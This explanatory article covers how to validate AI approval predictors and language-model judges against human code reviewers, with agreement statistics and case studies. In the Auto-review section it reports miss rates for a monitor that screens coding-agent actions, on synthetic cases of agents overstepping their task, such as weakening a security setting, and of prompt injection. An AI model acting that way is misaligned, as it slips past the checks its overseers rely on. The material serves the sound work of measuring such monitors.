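# Measuring how well learned approval predictors agree with human reviewers

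## What an approval predictor does and what validation must show

An approval predictor is a model that estimates whether a human reviewer would accept a given output. Organisations use one when machines produce more work than people can check. They use the model to decide ordinary cases and have people review the rest. Before relying on the model, an organisation needs to know how closely its predictions match reviewers' decisions and how much weight to give that agreement.

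Suppose that AI systems at a company write 1,000 code changes a day, and that an engineer customarily reads and approves each change before it joins the main codebase. At twenty minutes a change, this takes about 333 hours a day, the full working day of some forty engineers. The company cannot spare that many, so it uses a model to predict which changes its engineers would approve, and merges those without waiting for a person to review them.

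The figure of 1,000 is modest. Changes landing in the shared codebase of Anthropic, an AI company, rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has its own codebase, where a classifier decides whether a change needs approval from two people, one person or nobody, although changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day. Smaller teams can now use a similar ready-made tool. GitHub's assistant Copilot assesses whether a change is ready to approve in every code review it does, and administrators can let it approve changes, though GitHub's *Copilot code review can now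 approve pull requests* (2026) notes that this option is off by default.

### Forms of approval predictor

Approval predictors come in three common forms: trained classifiers, reward models and language-model judges.

To build a trained classifier, engineers label past code changes with reviewers' verdicts and fit a model that estimates the probability that a new change will be accepted. They then pick a threshold above which a change passes. Meta's Diff Risk Score, one component of RADAR, works the same way but estimates the chance of a bad outcome, chiefly a production incident (a fault that disrupts a live service), instead of the chance that a reviewer accepts the change. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Organisations inside Meta can set their own thresholds. For human-written changes, the default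 lets through only the lowest-risk 5%, while some AI-written changes, from sources with a strong safety record, qualify if they fall in the lowest-risk half.

A reward model learns from preferences. People see two outputs for the same task and pick the better one, and training adjusts the model until the outputs that people picked tend to get the higher scores. The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of outputs A and B, the chance that a person prefers A is

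1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

A reward model predicts a 50% chance that a reviewer will prefer the first of two outputs if their scores are equal, and about 88% if the first scores 2 points higher. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Engineers therefore cannot tell from a score alone whether an output is good enough, and those who want a yes or no from the model need separate data to find a cut-off.

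A language-model judge needs no special training. An engineer writes a prompt that sets out the standard, supplies the code change and asks a general language model for a verdict. RADAR contains one of these as well. The judge checks each part of a change against a list of safe signals, such as dead code removal or documentation updates, and a list of risk signals, such as logic errors or security holes. A change passes only if everything in it falls under a safe heading and the model states a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. (Nothing about the number 8 guarantees that reviewers would accept eight such changes in ten. Somebody has to check.)

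A predictor either gives a verdict on one item or chooses between two. Classifiers normally give verdicts, reward models are suited to choices, and a language-model judge can do either, depending on the prompt. If an agent writes two fixes for the same bug, the company can use a choice to predict which one its engineers would prefer. But both fixes may be unfit to merge, so deciding whether to merge one requires a verdict.

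### Drexler's proposal

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed using predictive models of human approval and disapproval as a safety measure. He argued that advanced AI could take the form of many bounded services, such as translation or engineering design, without any single all-purpose agent, and he called this comprehensive AI services. The approval models were meant to keep these services within bounds that people would accept. They would learn from written and filmed records of people reacting to what others do, such as news, fiction, advice columns, and court records. Volunteers could then try to fool the models with difficult cases, and the cases that succeeded would become new training data.

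Drexler expected such models to be imperfect, so he suggested asking people for advice when a model expects an action to concern them and is also unsure whether they would approve. A model that cannot tell whether people would approve of an action may still predict more reliably whether it would concern them. In the code pipeline, a new variable name that the engineers may or may not like does not need human review, because nobody would mind much either way. Publishing a password would alarm everyone, but the predictor can refuse on its own because the answer is obvious. A change that deletes old customer records, when the task only loosely called for it, meets both conditions and is escalated, meaning it is sent to an engineer to decide.

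Drexler proposed this design without testing it in experiments, but he could point to one precedent. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues had shown that a learned model of a human observer's approval could help train a system on difficult tasks, and today's reward models descend from that work. Drexler thought the criteria for approval might be fairly simple for self-driving cars and intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

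### A present-day case: Auto-review

OpenAI's Auto-review is a language-model judge that decides approval requests from Codex, the company's coding agent, in place of the user. It judges single actions, whereas the predictor in the pipeline judges whole code changes. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can read files and edit one folder but cannot reach the network. It needs permission to do anything else. Before Auto-review, users either answered each request themselves or switched the restrictions off.

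With Auto-review on, the request goes to a separate Codex agent. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives the exact action that needs approval and a shortened transcript containing the user's messages and the relevant commands and their results. It does not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it refuses, Codex must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row end the turn.

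*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often in auto-review mode than under the manual setting. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under the manual setting. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer path after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

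Interruptions fell from 720 to 3, but this measures only convenience. A predictor that approved all 720 requests would have caused no interruptions, so validation must count mistakes to distinguish such a predictor from a good reviewer.

### Two kinds of error

Each item falls into one of four cells when the predictor's decision is compared with the reference verdict, the human judgment used as the standard. The table shows invented numbers for one day of the pipeline.

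| | Reference verdict: good | Reference verdict: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictor accepts** | 931 (correct approvals) | 10 (false approvals) | 941 |
| **Predictor refuses** | 19 (false rejections) | 40 (correct refusals) | 59 |
| **Total** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

A false approval is a bad output that the predictor approves, and a false rejection is a good output that it rejects. The miss rate is the share of bad outputs that the predictor approves, here 10 of 50, or 20%. The false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects, here 19 of 950, or 2%. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are bad, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the miss rate the "false-negative rate" and the false rejection rate the "false-positive rate", but a writer who counts approval as the positive result would swap these labels.

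The 10 false approvals are 20% of the bad changes but only about 1% of the changes the predictor accepted. If the company switches to a cheaper coding agent and the base rate of bad changes rises from 5% to 20%, the second figure rises even if the predictor's miss rate and false rejection rate stay the same. Forty bad changes a day then get into the codebase instead of 10, and they make up nearly 5% of everything accepted.

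Raw agreement, the share of items on which the predictor and the reference give the same verdict, is 97.1% in the table. A model that accepted all 1,000 changes would have 95% raw agreement but miss every change the reference rejected. This is one reason researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two raters' overall verdict rates would produce by chance.

OpenAI's results for Auto-review fill in parts of such a table, but from different sources. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, so its false rejection rate was about 0.9%. Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure misses, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% (a miss rate of 9.7%) of the cases in which an agent overstepped its task, for instance by weakening a security setting. For prompt injection, where an attacker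 hides instructions in material that the agent reads, it denied 99.3% of cases across three categories of attack. It denied 90.2% across all categories, though the OpenAI team considered most of the extra misses not serious enough to block.

These numbers don't include the base rate of dangerous actions, which is needed to work out how many of the 713 approvals in the snapshot were mistakes. The seven denials allow a rough estimate if we assume they were all correct. If m is the miss rate on real dangerous actions, then about 7 / (1 − m) of the 720 requests were dangerous, and about 7m / (1 − m) dangerous requests were approved. That is less than one if m is 9.7%, as on the synthetic overstepping cases, seven if m is 50%, and 63 if m is 90%. The snapshot is compatible with all three, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the synthetic cases resemble the real ones.

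### Three targets

Every number in the table depends on what counts as "bad". An output could count as bad if this reviewer judged it bad, if a careful panel would judge it bad given time and context, or if it is in fact unacceptable, regardless of what anyone says.

For example, a change to an online shop's checkout code might resend the payment request if the payment company does not answer within five seconds. The reviewer sees twelve tidy lines and passing tests, and accepts the change. A panel of three engineers with an hour to spend would ask what happens if the first request arrived and only the answer was lost. The customer might pay twice, so the panel would refuse the change. In fact, the change is harmless because the payment company discards any second request with the same order number, although its documentation does not mention this.

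Suppose the predictor accepts this change. Its decision is correct when scored against the reviewer's verdict, but a false approval when scored against the panel's. It is also correct when scored against the facts, though only by luck. The panel's verdict can also differ from the facts in a more harmful way. If the agent had added a safeguard against double payment, the panel would have accepted the change, but customers would still have paid twice if the payment company's servers ignored that safeguard under heavy load.

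Agreement measures how well the predictor's verdicts match those of the reviewer or the panel, depending on whose verdicts the company collected. It cannot measure whether the change is in fact acceptable, because the behavior of the payment company's servers doesn't depend on anyone's verdict. In 2019, Drexler drew a related distinction between predicting whether people would approve of an event and predicting the event itself. He wrote that a model of approval may work well on consequences that someone has foreseen and still fail on those that nobody has.

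The gap between the reviewer and the panel is real. Trębacz and colleagues say they built Auto-review partly because tired or inexpert users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences. Yet the 99.1% approval rate uses those same users' approvals as its reference. It shows that Auto-review seldom blocks what users would have allowed, some of which may have been unwise.

Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, changes reviewed by RADAR caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. In a loosely worded footnote, they add that experts examined the incidents by hand, and they seem to mean that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If that reading is correct, reviewers would have agreed with the predictor on every change that caused an incident, even though all of those changes were bad.

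Incidents and reverts (changes that engineers later undo) are more direct evidence of whether a change was sound than any verdict. The Claude Code team uses both as a guardrail while it cuts human review time, and Wang calls whether a human read the code an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong. But these outcomes can also mislead. RADAR sends riskier changes to people by design, so the changes it handles would probably have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them, and its low incident rate does not show that it reviews better than an engineer. Engineers also revert a bad change only after someone notices the fault, which can take months if the code runs once a year.

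## Collecting human verdicts to compare against

Engineers merge and close code changes for many reasons besides quality, so a company's log of those decisions is a poor reference for validating its predictor. The log is convenient, because the company's code-hosting site usually already holds a large number of these verdicts, and comparing the predictor with them would take almost no work.

Fresh verdicts are better. The company draws changes at random from those the predictor will be used on, writes down what makes a change acceptable, and has several engineers judge the same changes independently. The engineers don't see the predictor's verdict or who or what wrote the change, and they may answer "cannot tell".

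### What approval logs leave out

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined the reasons for the recorded outcomes of pull requests that AI coding agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. A pull request is a proposed code change that is merged into a project if accepted. They started with 11,048 closed requests, dropped 1,249 on which no human had commented, and inspected a sample of 717 by hand. Two people independently classified each one using its comments, test results and revision history.

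Of the 353 rejected requests in the sample, 126 (35.7%) reflected clear failures by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's remark that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2%) were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or going stale. The researchers found no visible reason for the remaining 117 (33.1%). Some of those were probably bad changes too, so the share of agent failures could be anywhere from 35.7% to 68.8%. Even at the top of that range, nearly a third of the rejections had nothing to do with quality. An evaluator who treated every rejection in such a log as a judgment of quality would record a false approval each time the predictor accepted a sound change that a maintainer had closed as a duplicate.

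Recorded approvals have a different problem, which is that they may not reflect a careful review of the version the predictor judged. Of the 364 merged requests, 28 were merged after the agent revised its work in response to a reviewer, and another 28 after a reviewer added corrections personally. In those 15.4% of cases, the reviewer approved the final version, but the predictor may have judged the first. Another 288 were merged with no visible feedback, which could mean that a careful reader found nothing wrong or that nobody read closely.

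The mix of rejection reasons also varied by agent. Clear failures made up 47.8% of the rejections for OpenAI's Codex but 24.2% for Devin, whose requests more often closed for workflow reasons. Peralta and colleagues suspect that the projects' habits explain much of this difference. A company's internal log may contain fewer duplicates and abandoned requests than a busy open-source project does, but someone would have to read a sample to check.

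Logs become less useful for comparison once a predictor is in use, because engineers then see only the changes it escalates. The log has no human verdicts on the changes the predictor accepted, which include all the false approvals.

### Drawing the sample

The sample should come from the same agents, codebases and kinds of task that the predictor will handle. If the company is about to switch coding agents, the sample should come from the new agent's changes. The changes should be chosen at random, because people who pick them by hand tend to pick interesting ones.

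The sample size needed depends mostly on how rare bad changes are. If 5% of changes are bad, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 bad ones. If the predictor accepts 4 of those 20, its measured miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 42%. A sample of 2,000, with about 100 bad changes, would narrow the interval to about 13% to 29% at the same miss rate. With three reviewers per change and twenty minutes per review, the smaller sample takes 400 hours of engineers' time and the larger one takes 2,000.

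Uneven sampling saves some of this work. On the invented day described earlier, the predictor accepted 941 changes and refused 59. Engineers could review all 59 refusals and a random 94 of the acceptances, then count each reviewed acceptance ten times. The estimates are unbiased as long as the 94 are chosen at random and the evaluator applies the weights. This method measures false rejections with few reviews. It helps much less with false approvals, because one more or one fewer bad change among the 94 moves the estimate by about 10, so the company still needs many days of acceptances to estimate that number precisely.

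### Criteria and reviewers

Engineers asked only "Would you merge this?" will each apply their own standard. For example, one may refuse any change without tests, while another accepts tests added the following week. Written criteria should specify which faults block a merge and how far reviewers should go to find them. In the payment example, the criteria would specify whether reviewers must consult the payment company's documentation.

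Different groups of reviewers weigh different things. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between pairs of patches for security flaws and explain why. The students mentioned security in 49% of their explanations, but the professionals did so in only 27%. The professionals cited good coding practices more often (14% against 3%). They may have taken the security of the patches for granted, since the researchers had told everyone that both patches in each pair passed the relevant tests. Either way, a company that collected verdicts from interns but had senior engineers approve real changes would be validating its predictor against people who judge patches differently from its actual approvers.

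Low agreement between reviewers can be a sign that the criteria are too vague. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, human graders' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.47. A value of 1 means graders give each document the same score, and 0 means their scores for one document are no more alike than their scores for different documents. The correlation between a language-model grader and the humans was 0.56. The researchers interpreted the low agreement among humans as a sign that the scoring guide was ambiguous. Careless grading could produce the same number, so it makes sense to ask reviewers for their reasons before rewriting the criteria. A trial round on a few dozen changes is enough to reveal the worst gaps in the criteria.

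At least two people need to judge each change to show how often reviewers agree with one another, because that rate limits how well any predictor can agree with them. They must decide before they see each other's comments. Ordinary code review pages display earlier comments, so the company has to give each reviewer a separate copy of the change.

The number of different reviewers also matters. A hundred verdicts from one strict engineer are less representative of engineers in general than a hundred from ten engineers. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that, for one dataset of toxic comments, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items. Judging code changes against written criteria is probably less subjective than judging toxicity, and few companies could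 have each change reviewed twenty times. But a company can at least assign reviewers at random, so that one person's habits do not skew the verdicts on a whole class of changes.

### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study that followed much of this procedure. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An AI agent writes a patch for each issue, and automated tests check the patch. The tests are a crude approval predictor, and METR in effect checked them against the verdicts of maintainers, who decide what enters a project.

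Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. Five models wrote the patches, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers where a patch came from, and it spread patches for the same issue over separate rounds. Maintainers either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave a main reason, such as a bug or poor code quality.

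The main comparison uses maintainers' reviews of patches that had passed the tests. METR assumed that maintainers would also reject the patches that failed. To check this, it had maintainers look at some failed patches for 27 issues, and a valid patch had failed the tests for only one of those issues.

Each patch went to a single maintainer, so METR could not compare two maintainers' verdicts directly. To gauge the noise in the verdicts, it instead mixed the AI patches with 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. On average they rated these about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many rejections probably concerned finishing touches on which maintainers differ.

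METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted score was

34 / 68 = 50%.

The maintainer scores were adjusted on the assumption that maintainers who reject a third of patches known to be good enough will also reject some AI patches that are good enough. The test scores needed no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests. After the adjustment, the models' maintainer scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR summarizes the result as maintainers not merging roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

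The division is reliable only if maintainers are equally likely to refuse a good patch whether a human or an AI wrote it, and never accept a bad one. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, of which maintainers accepted 32 (68%). The 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%, so a raw score of 34% could become anything from 43% to 63% after the division. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

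Other features of the study affect the gap in different directions. Maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. However, the agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and METR does not read the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed patches for pytest, so its larger gap could reflect the project's standards or that person's own. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so today's agents may do better.

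The tests still can't stand in for maintainers, since the gap appeared in all three projects with or without the adjustment. A company can use METR's technique with little effort by mixing a few dozen changes that it merged last year into the review queue and counting how many its engineers would merge again.

### Hiding the predictor's verdict

Engineers who see the predictor's verdict before giving their own tend to move towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. This is especially harmful in a validation study because it inflates the agreement the study is meant to measure.

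In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how a language model's suggestions affect human tagging. They preregistered the experiment, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 410 online workers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. In the main part, five people tagged each of 200 excerpts, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by GPT-4.

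The majority vote of people who hadn't seen GPT-4's suggestions included 40% of the tags it had suggested. When people could see the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. The researchers scored GPT-4 against both sets of verdicts using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's tags that people also chose with the share of people's tags that the model suggested. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided verdicts and 0.79 against the verdicts of people who had seen its text suggestions. Its tags were the same in both comparisons, so the entire improvement came from the change in the human verdicts.

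Agreement among the human reviewers also rises, so measuring it does not reveal the problem. All five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked unaided, and on 28% to 38% when they saw the suggestions.

These were online workers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might resist better. Some evidence comes from code review itself. In an experiment with 29 developers, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that those who started from a ChatGPT review kept on average 89% of the issues it raised. Many of those issues were presumably real, so the 89% does not measure undue influence. More worryingly, these developers looked mainly at the places ChatGPT had flagged, and its review did not help them find more serious faults. If reviewers look mainly where the predictor has flagged problems, a fault that both miss counts as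 agreement.

The effect also occurs on tasks with a right answer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that on an objective task, people with a favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected than sceptics did.

One small study suggests otherwise. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators labelled the emotional tone of texts, first with a model's labels in view and then without them. Agreement fell only slightly without the labels, and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. With two annotators and a first batch of 40 texts, the study was too small to rule out a large effect. Showing labels does not always save time, either. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people who saw GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for those who did not, perhaps partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

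A company can measure how strongly its own engineers anchor by asking them twice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, compares a person's unaided estimate b with the final estimate a, given after seeing the AI's prediction p:

|a − b| / (|a − p| + |a − b|).

Suppose an engineer puts the chance that a change is safe at 40%, sees the predictor's estimate of 90%, and settles on 80%. The engineer's shift toward the predictor is 40 / (10 + 40) = 0.8, where 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption of the predictor's estimate. The engineer may have been right to move, but only the first estimate can serve as a reference verdict for validation.

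### Hiding the author

Who reviewers think wrote a change also affects how they review it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as generated by a language model. Participants looked at labelled passages for up to 60% longer, and 12 of the 32 applied different criteria to them, such as paying more attention to logical correctness. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. The study did not measure whether participants found the faults, so it does not show whether the extra time improved their reviews.

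The security-patch experiment used the opposite deception. AI models had written every patch, but after each choice Iannone and colleagues told participants that a human had written one of the two. Most participants ignored this claim, but some switched to the supposedly human patch, and a few admitted that its origin was the reason.

Deleting the author's name may not hide who wrote a patch. METR concedes that maintainers could have guessed from the style. Evaluators can also remove signatures and automatic comments, then ask reviewers at the end which changes they think an AI wrote. Guesses no better than chance would suggest that the blinding worked.

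If a company wants to predict its engineers' everyday decisions, it should perhaps show reviewers who wrote each change, because engineers know in their daily work when an agent wrote one. But if the target is whether a change meets the written criteria, its origin is irrelevant and reviewers should not see it.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

"Cannot tell" is for reviewers who lack information, for example because the change depends on a service whose behaviour is undocumented. Without that option, they have to guess, and their guesses are recorded as verdicts. For this reason, Peralta and colleagues kept an "unknown" category for ambiguous cases.

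Evaluators should not drop "cannot tell" answers without reporting it, because the remaining changes are easier to judge. Suppose reviewers cannot tell on 40 of 400 changes, and the predictor agrees with them on 342 of the other 360, or 95%. Agreement over all 400 would be between 85.5% and 95.5%, depending on how often the predictor would have matched the reviewers' verdicts on the remaining 40.

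A reviewer with all the information may still find both verdicts reasonable, because the criteria allow either. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They argue that forcing reviewers to pick one answer can lead an organisation to choose the wrong judge.

Suppose reviewers judge 100 code changes. For 60 of them, every reviewer thinks that only acceptance is defensible. The other 40 repeat ten lines of code where a shared function would do. The criteria don't mention repetition, and every reviewer thinks that either verdict is defensible. When the form allows only one answer, most reviewers accept these changes too, so the majority verdict is "accept" on all 100. Judge A accepts everything and agrees with the majority on all 100. Judge B rejects the 40 and agrees on only 60, so the company picks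 Judge A.

But if the company wants to hold back any change that most reviewers consider reasonable to refuse, Judge B is right on all 100 changes and Judge A is wrong on 40. If the company only needs each verdict to be one that reviewers find defensible, the two judges are equally good. The company cannot distinguish these situations using the forced answers, because they record which verdict reviewers chose but not that reviewers found both verdicts reasonable.

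Guerdan and colleagues propose that reviewers mark every answer they consider reasonable (a "response set") rather than being forced to pick only one. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, judges chosen using forced answers performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets.

A case study in the paper's first version shows that the best choice of judge can depend on the missing information. Guerdan and colleagues compared five judges on a dataset of online comments in which each rater had given one answer, and the available data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with the majority. It was the best choice if none of the raters behind the combined answer would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. If 30% of them would have, its decisions to allow or remove a comment matched the human ratings only 55% of the time, compared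 with 84% for Mistral Small. The researchers had to assume the percentage because they could not estimate it from the dataset.

For the code pipeline, the form could offer four answers: accept, refuse, either is defensible, and cannot tell. More specific criteria also help. Once the company adds a rule about repeated code, each of the 40 doubtful changes has one right answer, so a forced choice loses no information. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a loosely specified one.

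### Combining the verdicts

When reviewers disagree, the company can take the majority verdict, ask an expert to decide, or keep the full spread.

A majority vote is simple and removes isolated mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But their mistakes are often not independent. In the payment example, three hurried reviewers could all forget to ask what happens when only the reply gets lost, and their unanimous verdict would be wrong. Recording only the majority verdict also hides whether reviewers split 2–1 or agreed 3–0.

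Expert adjudication works best when reviewers disagree because one of them noticed something the others missed. The expert reads the reasons on both sides, takes more time and gives a final verdict. Reviewers should record their own verdicts before any discussion, and the expert should not know what the predictor said. Sending the expert some unanimous cases also helps, since adjudicating only the disputes leaves shared mistakes uncorrected. However, the expert's taste can become the standard, particularly where the criteria allow either verdict.

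Keeping the full spread means recording, say, that 7 of 10 reviewers would accept a change. An evaluator can then check whether the predictor gives that change a probability near 70%, which a single "accept" would not allow. This takes more reviewers, because with three the share can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Even so, in the same simulations, going from one reviewer to three improved the choice of judge more than any other factor the researchers varied. With one rating per item, 30% of the decisions to allow or suppress an item differed from those the whole population of raters would have produced.

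The choice depends on what the company wants to predict. The full spread of verdicts suits a predictor of what an ordinary reviewer would do, and adjudication comes closer to the careful panel's judgment. Whichever it uses, the company should store every individual verdict with the reviewer's reason and compute any majority from those, because it can't recover individual verdicts from a majority.

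## Computing agreement and correcting it for chance

Once the company has collected the reference verdicts, it can count how often the predictor matches them. A predictor that approves everything can score well on this count, so statisticians have devised several coefficients as alternatives. Some of these rank the same two predictors in opposite orders.

Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 changes and reject 20. Predictor A approves all 1,000. Predictor B rejects 15 of the 20 changes that reviewers rejected, but also rejects 30 that they approved.

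| | Reviewers accept | Reviewers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictor B accepts** | 950 | 5 | 955 |
| **Predictor B rejects** | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| **Total** | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

### Raw agreement and agreement per verdict

Predictor A identifies none of the reviewers' rejections, yet its raw agreement with them is 98% (980 matching verdicts out of 1,000), higher than Predictor B's 96.5%. Raw agreement is easy to understand and works well enough when reviewers accept and reject about equally often, but when one verdict is much more common, it should be reported with other measures.

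The simplest addition is to compute agreement separately for each verdict. For rejections, the formula is

2 × (changes both reject) / (predictor's rejections + reviewers' rejections).

On rejections, Predictor B gets 30 / 65, or 46%, and Predictor A gets zero. On acceptances they are almost equal, at 98% and 99%. Swapping the predictor and the reviewers does not change the result, so the formula does not assume that either side is right. The formula is the F1 score from the tagging experiment, applied to rejections. A company should report agreement per verdict whichever other coefficient it chooses, because doing so takes no extra data and shows where the disagreements are.

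### Cohen's kappa

The formula for kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. To find p_e, imagine that each rater keeps the same overall share of acceptances but hands out verdicts at random. Predictor B accepts 95.5% of changes and the reviewers accept 98%, so

p_e = 0.955 × 0.98 + 0.045 × 0.02 = 0.9368

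κ = (0.965 − 0.9368) / (1 − 0.9368) ≈ 0.45.

Predictor B's raw agreement is 2.8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 6.3. Predictor A's raw agreement and chance agreement are both 98%, so its kappa is 0. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Kappa is the right choice when two raters each judge the same items once, neither is the authority, and both verdicts are reasonably common. It is undefined if both raters give the same single verdict to every item, because the formula then divides zero by zero. This happened in *AVCORP* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to detect deception in a hidden-role game. Two annotators passed all 200 reasoning traces they checked, and a language-model judge passed 199 of them. The judge's kappa with either annotator is 0, although it agrees with each of them on 99.5% of the traces.

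### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the observed disagreement, 3.5% for Predictor B. D_e is the disagreement expected from pooling all 2,000 verdicts, 65 of them rejections, and pairing them at random. It is about 6.3%, so alpha is 0.44. Alpha differs slightly from kappa because kappa keeps the two sides' verdict rates separate instead of pooling them.

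With two raters and a plain accept or reject, alpha adds little. It is useful with more than two raters, or when some raters judged only part of the sample, for example when a company assigns each change to three engineers out of ten. Alpha can also handle graded verdicts, so on a scale from 1 to 5 it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses alpha to compare several judges at once. It also reports raw agreement because alpha, like kappa, can be low or unstable when one label dominates.

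### Prevalence-adjusted kappa

Prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, fixes chance agreement at 50% for two verdicts, whatever the raters' actual rates. The formula then reduces to 2 × p_o − 1. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which evaluates simulations of legal settings, gives the version for k categories:

(p_o − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

The useless Predictor A again scores higher than Predictor B on PABAK, 0.96 to 0.93, because for a fixed number of categories PABAK is just raw agreement on a different scale. Gwet's AC1, another popular alternative, also ranks the useless predictor higher here. It sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of rejections, and gives Predictor A 0.98 and Predictor B 0.96. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) repeats a warning from the statisticians Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the model of chance and does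 not repair kappa.

PABAK is reasonable for comparing raw agreement across tasks with different numbers of categories. It also helps explain a low kappa. If PABAK is high and kappa is low, the raters seldom disagree, but they also seldom agree on the rare verdict. PABAK should not be the main evidence for an approval predictor, because the rare verdict is the one the company most needs the predictor to get right.

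### Balanced accuracy

If the company trusts its reference verdicts, perhaps because experts adjudicated them, it no longer needs to treat the two sides alike. It can ask how often the predictor is right about bad changes and how often about good ones, and average the two rates:

balanced accuracy = (share of bad changes rejected + share of good changes accepted) / 2.

Predictor B scores (15/20 + 950/980) / 2, or about 0.86. Predictor A scores 0.5, as would a coin.

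Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure for choosing language-model judges. They want judges that can compare how often different models misbehave. Suppose a share x of a model's outputs is bad, and the judge has miss rate m and false rejection rate f. The judge then rejects a share

y = (1 − m)x + f(1 − x).

If the true share rises by some amount, the rejected share rises by (1 − m − f) times that amount. This factor is called Youden's J, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. For Predictor B, J is 0.72. If a new coding agent raised the share of bad changes from 2% to 4%, Predictor B's rejections would rise from 4.5% to 5.9%, so the company would see an increase of 1.4 points instead of 2. A predictor with a higher J shrinks real differences less.

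The team tested the idea in 100,000 simulated contests among three judges, in which the best judge was the one that ranked five models most accurately. Selecting by balanced accuracy found that judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary accuracy and 62% for F1.

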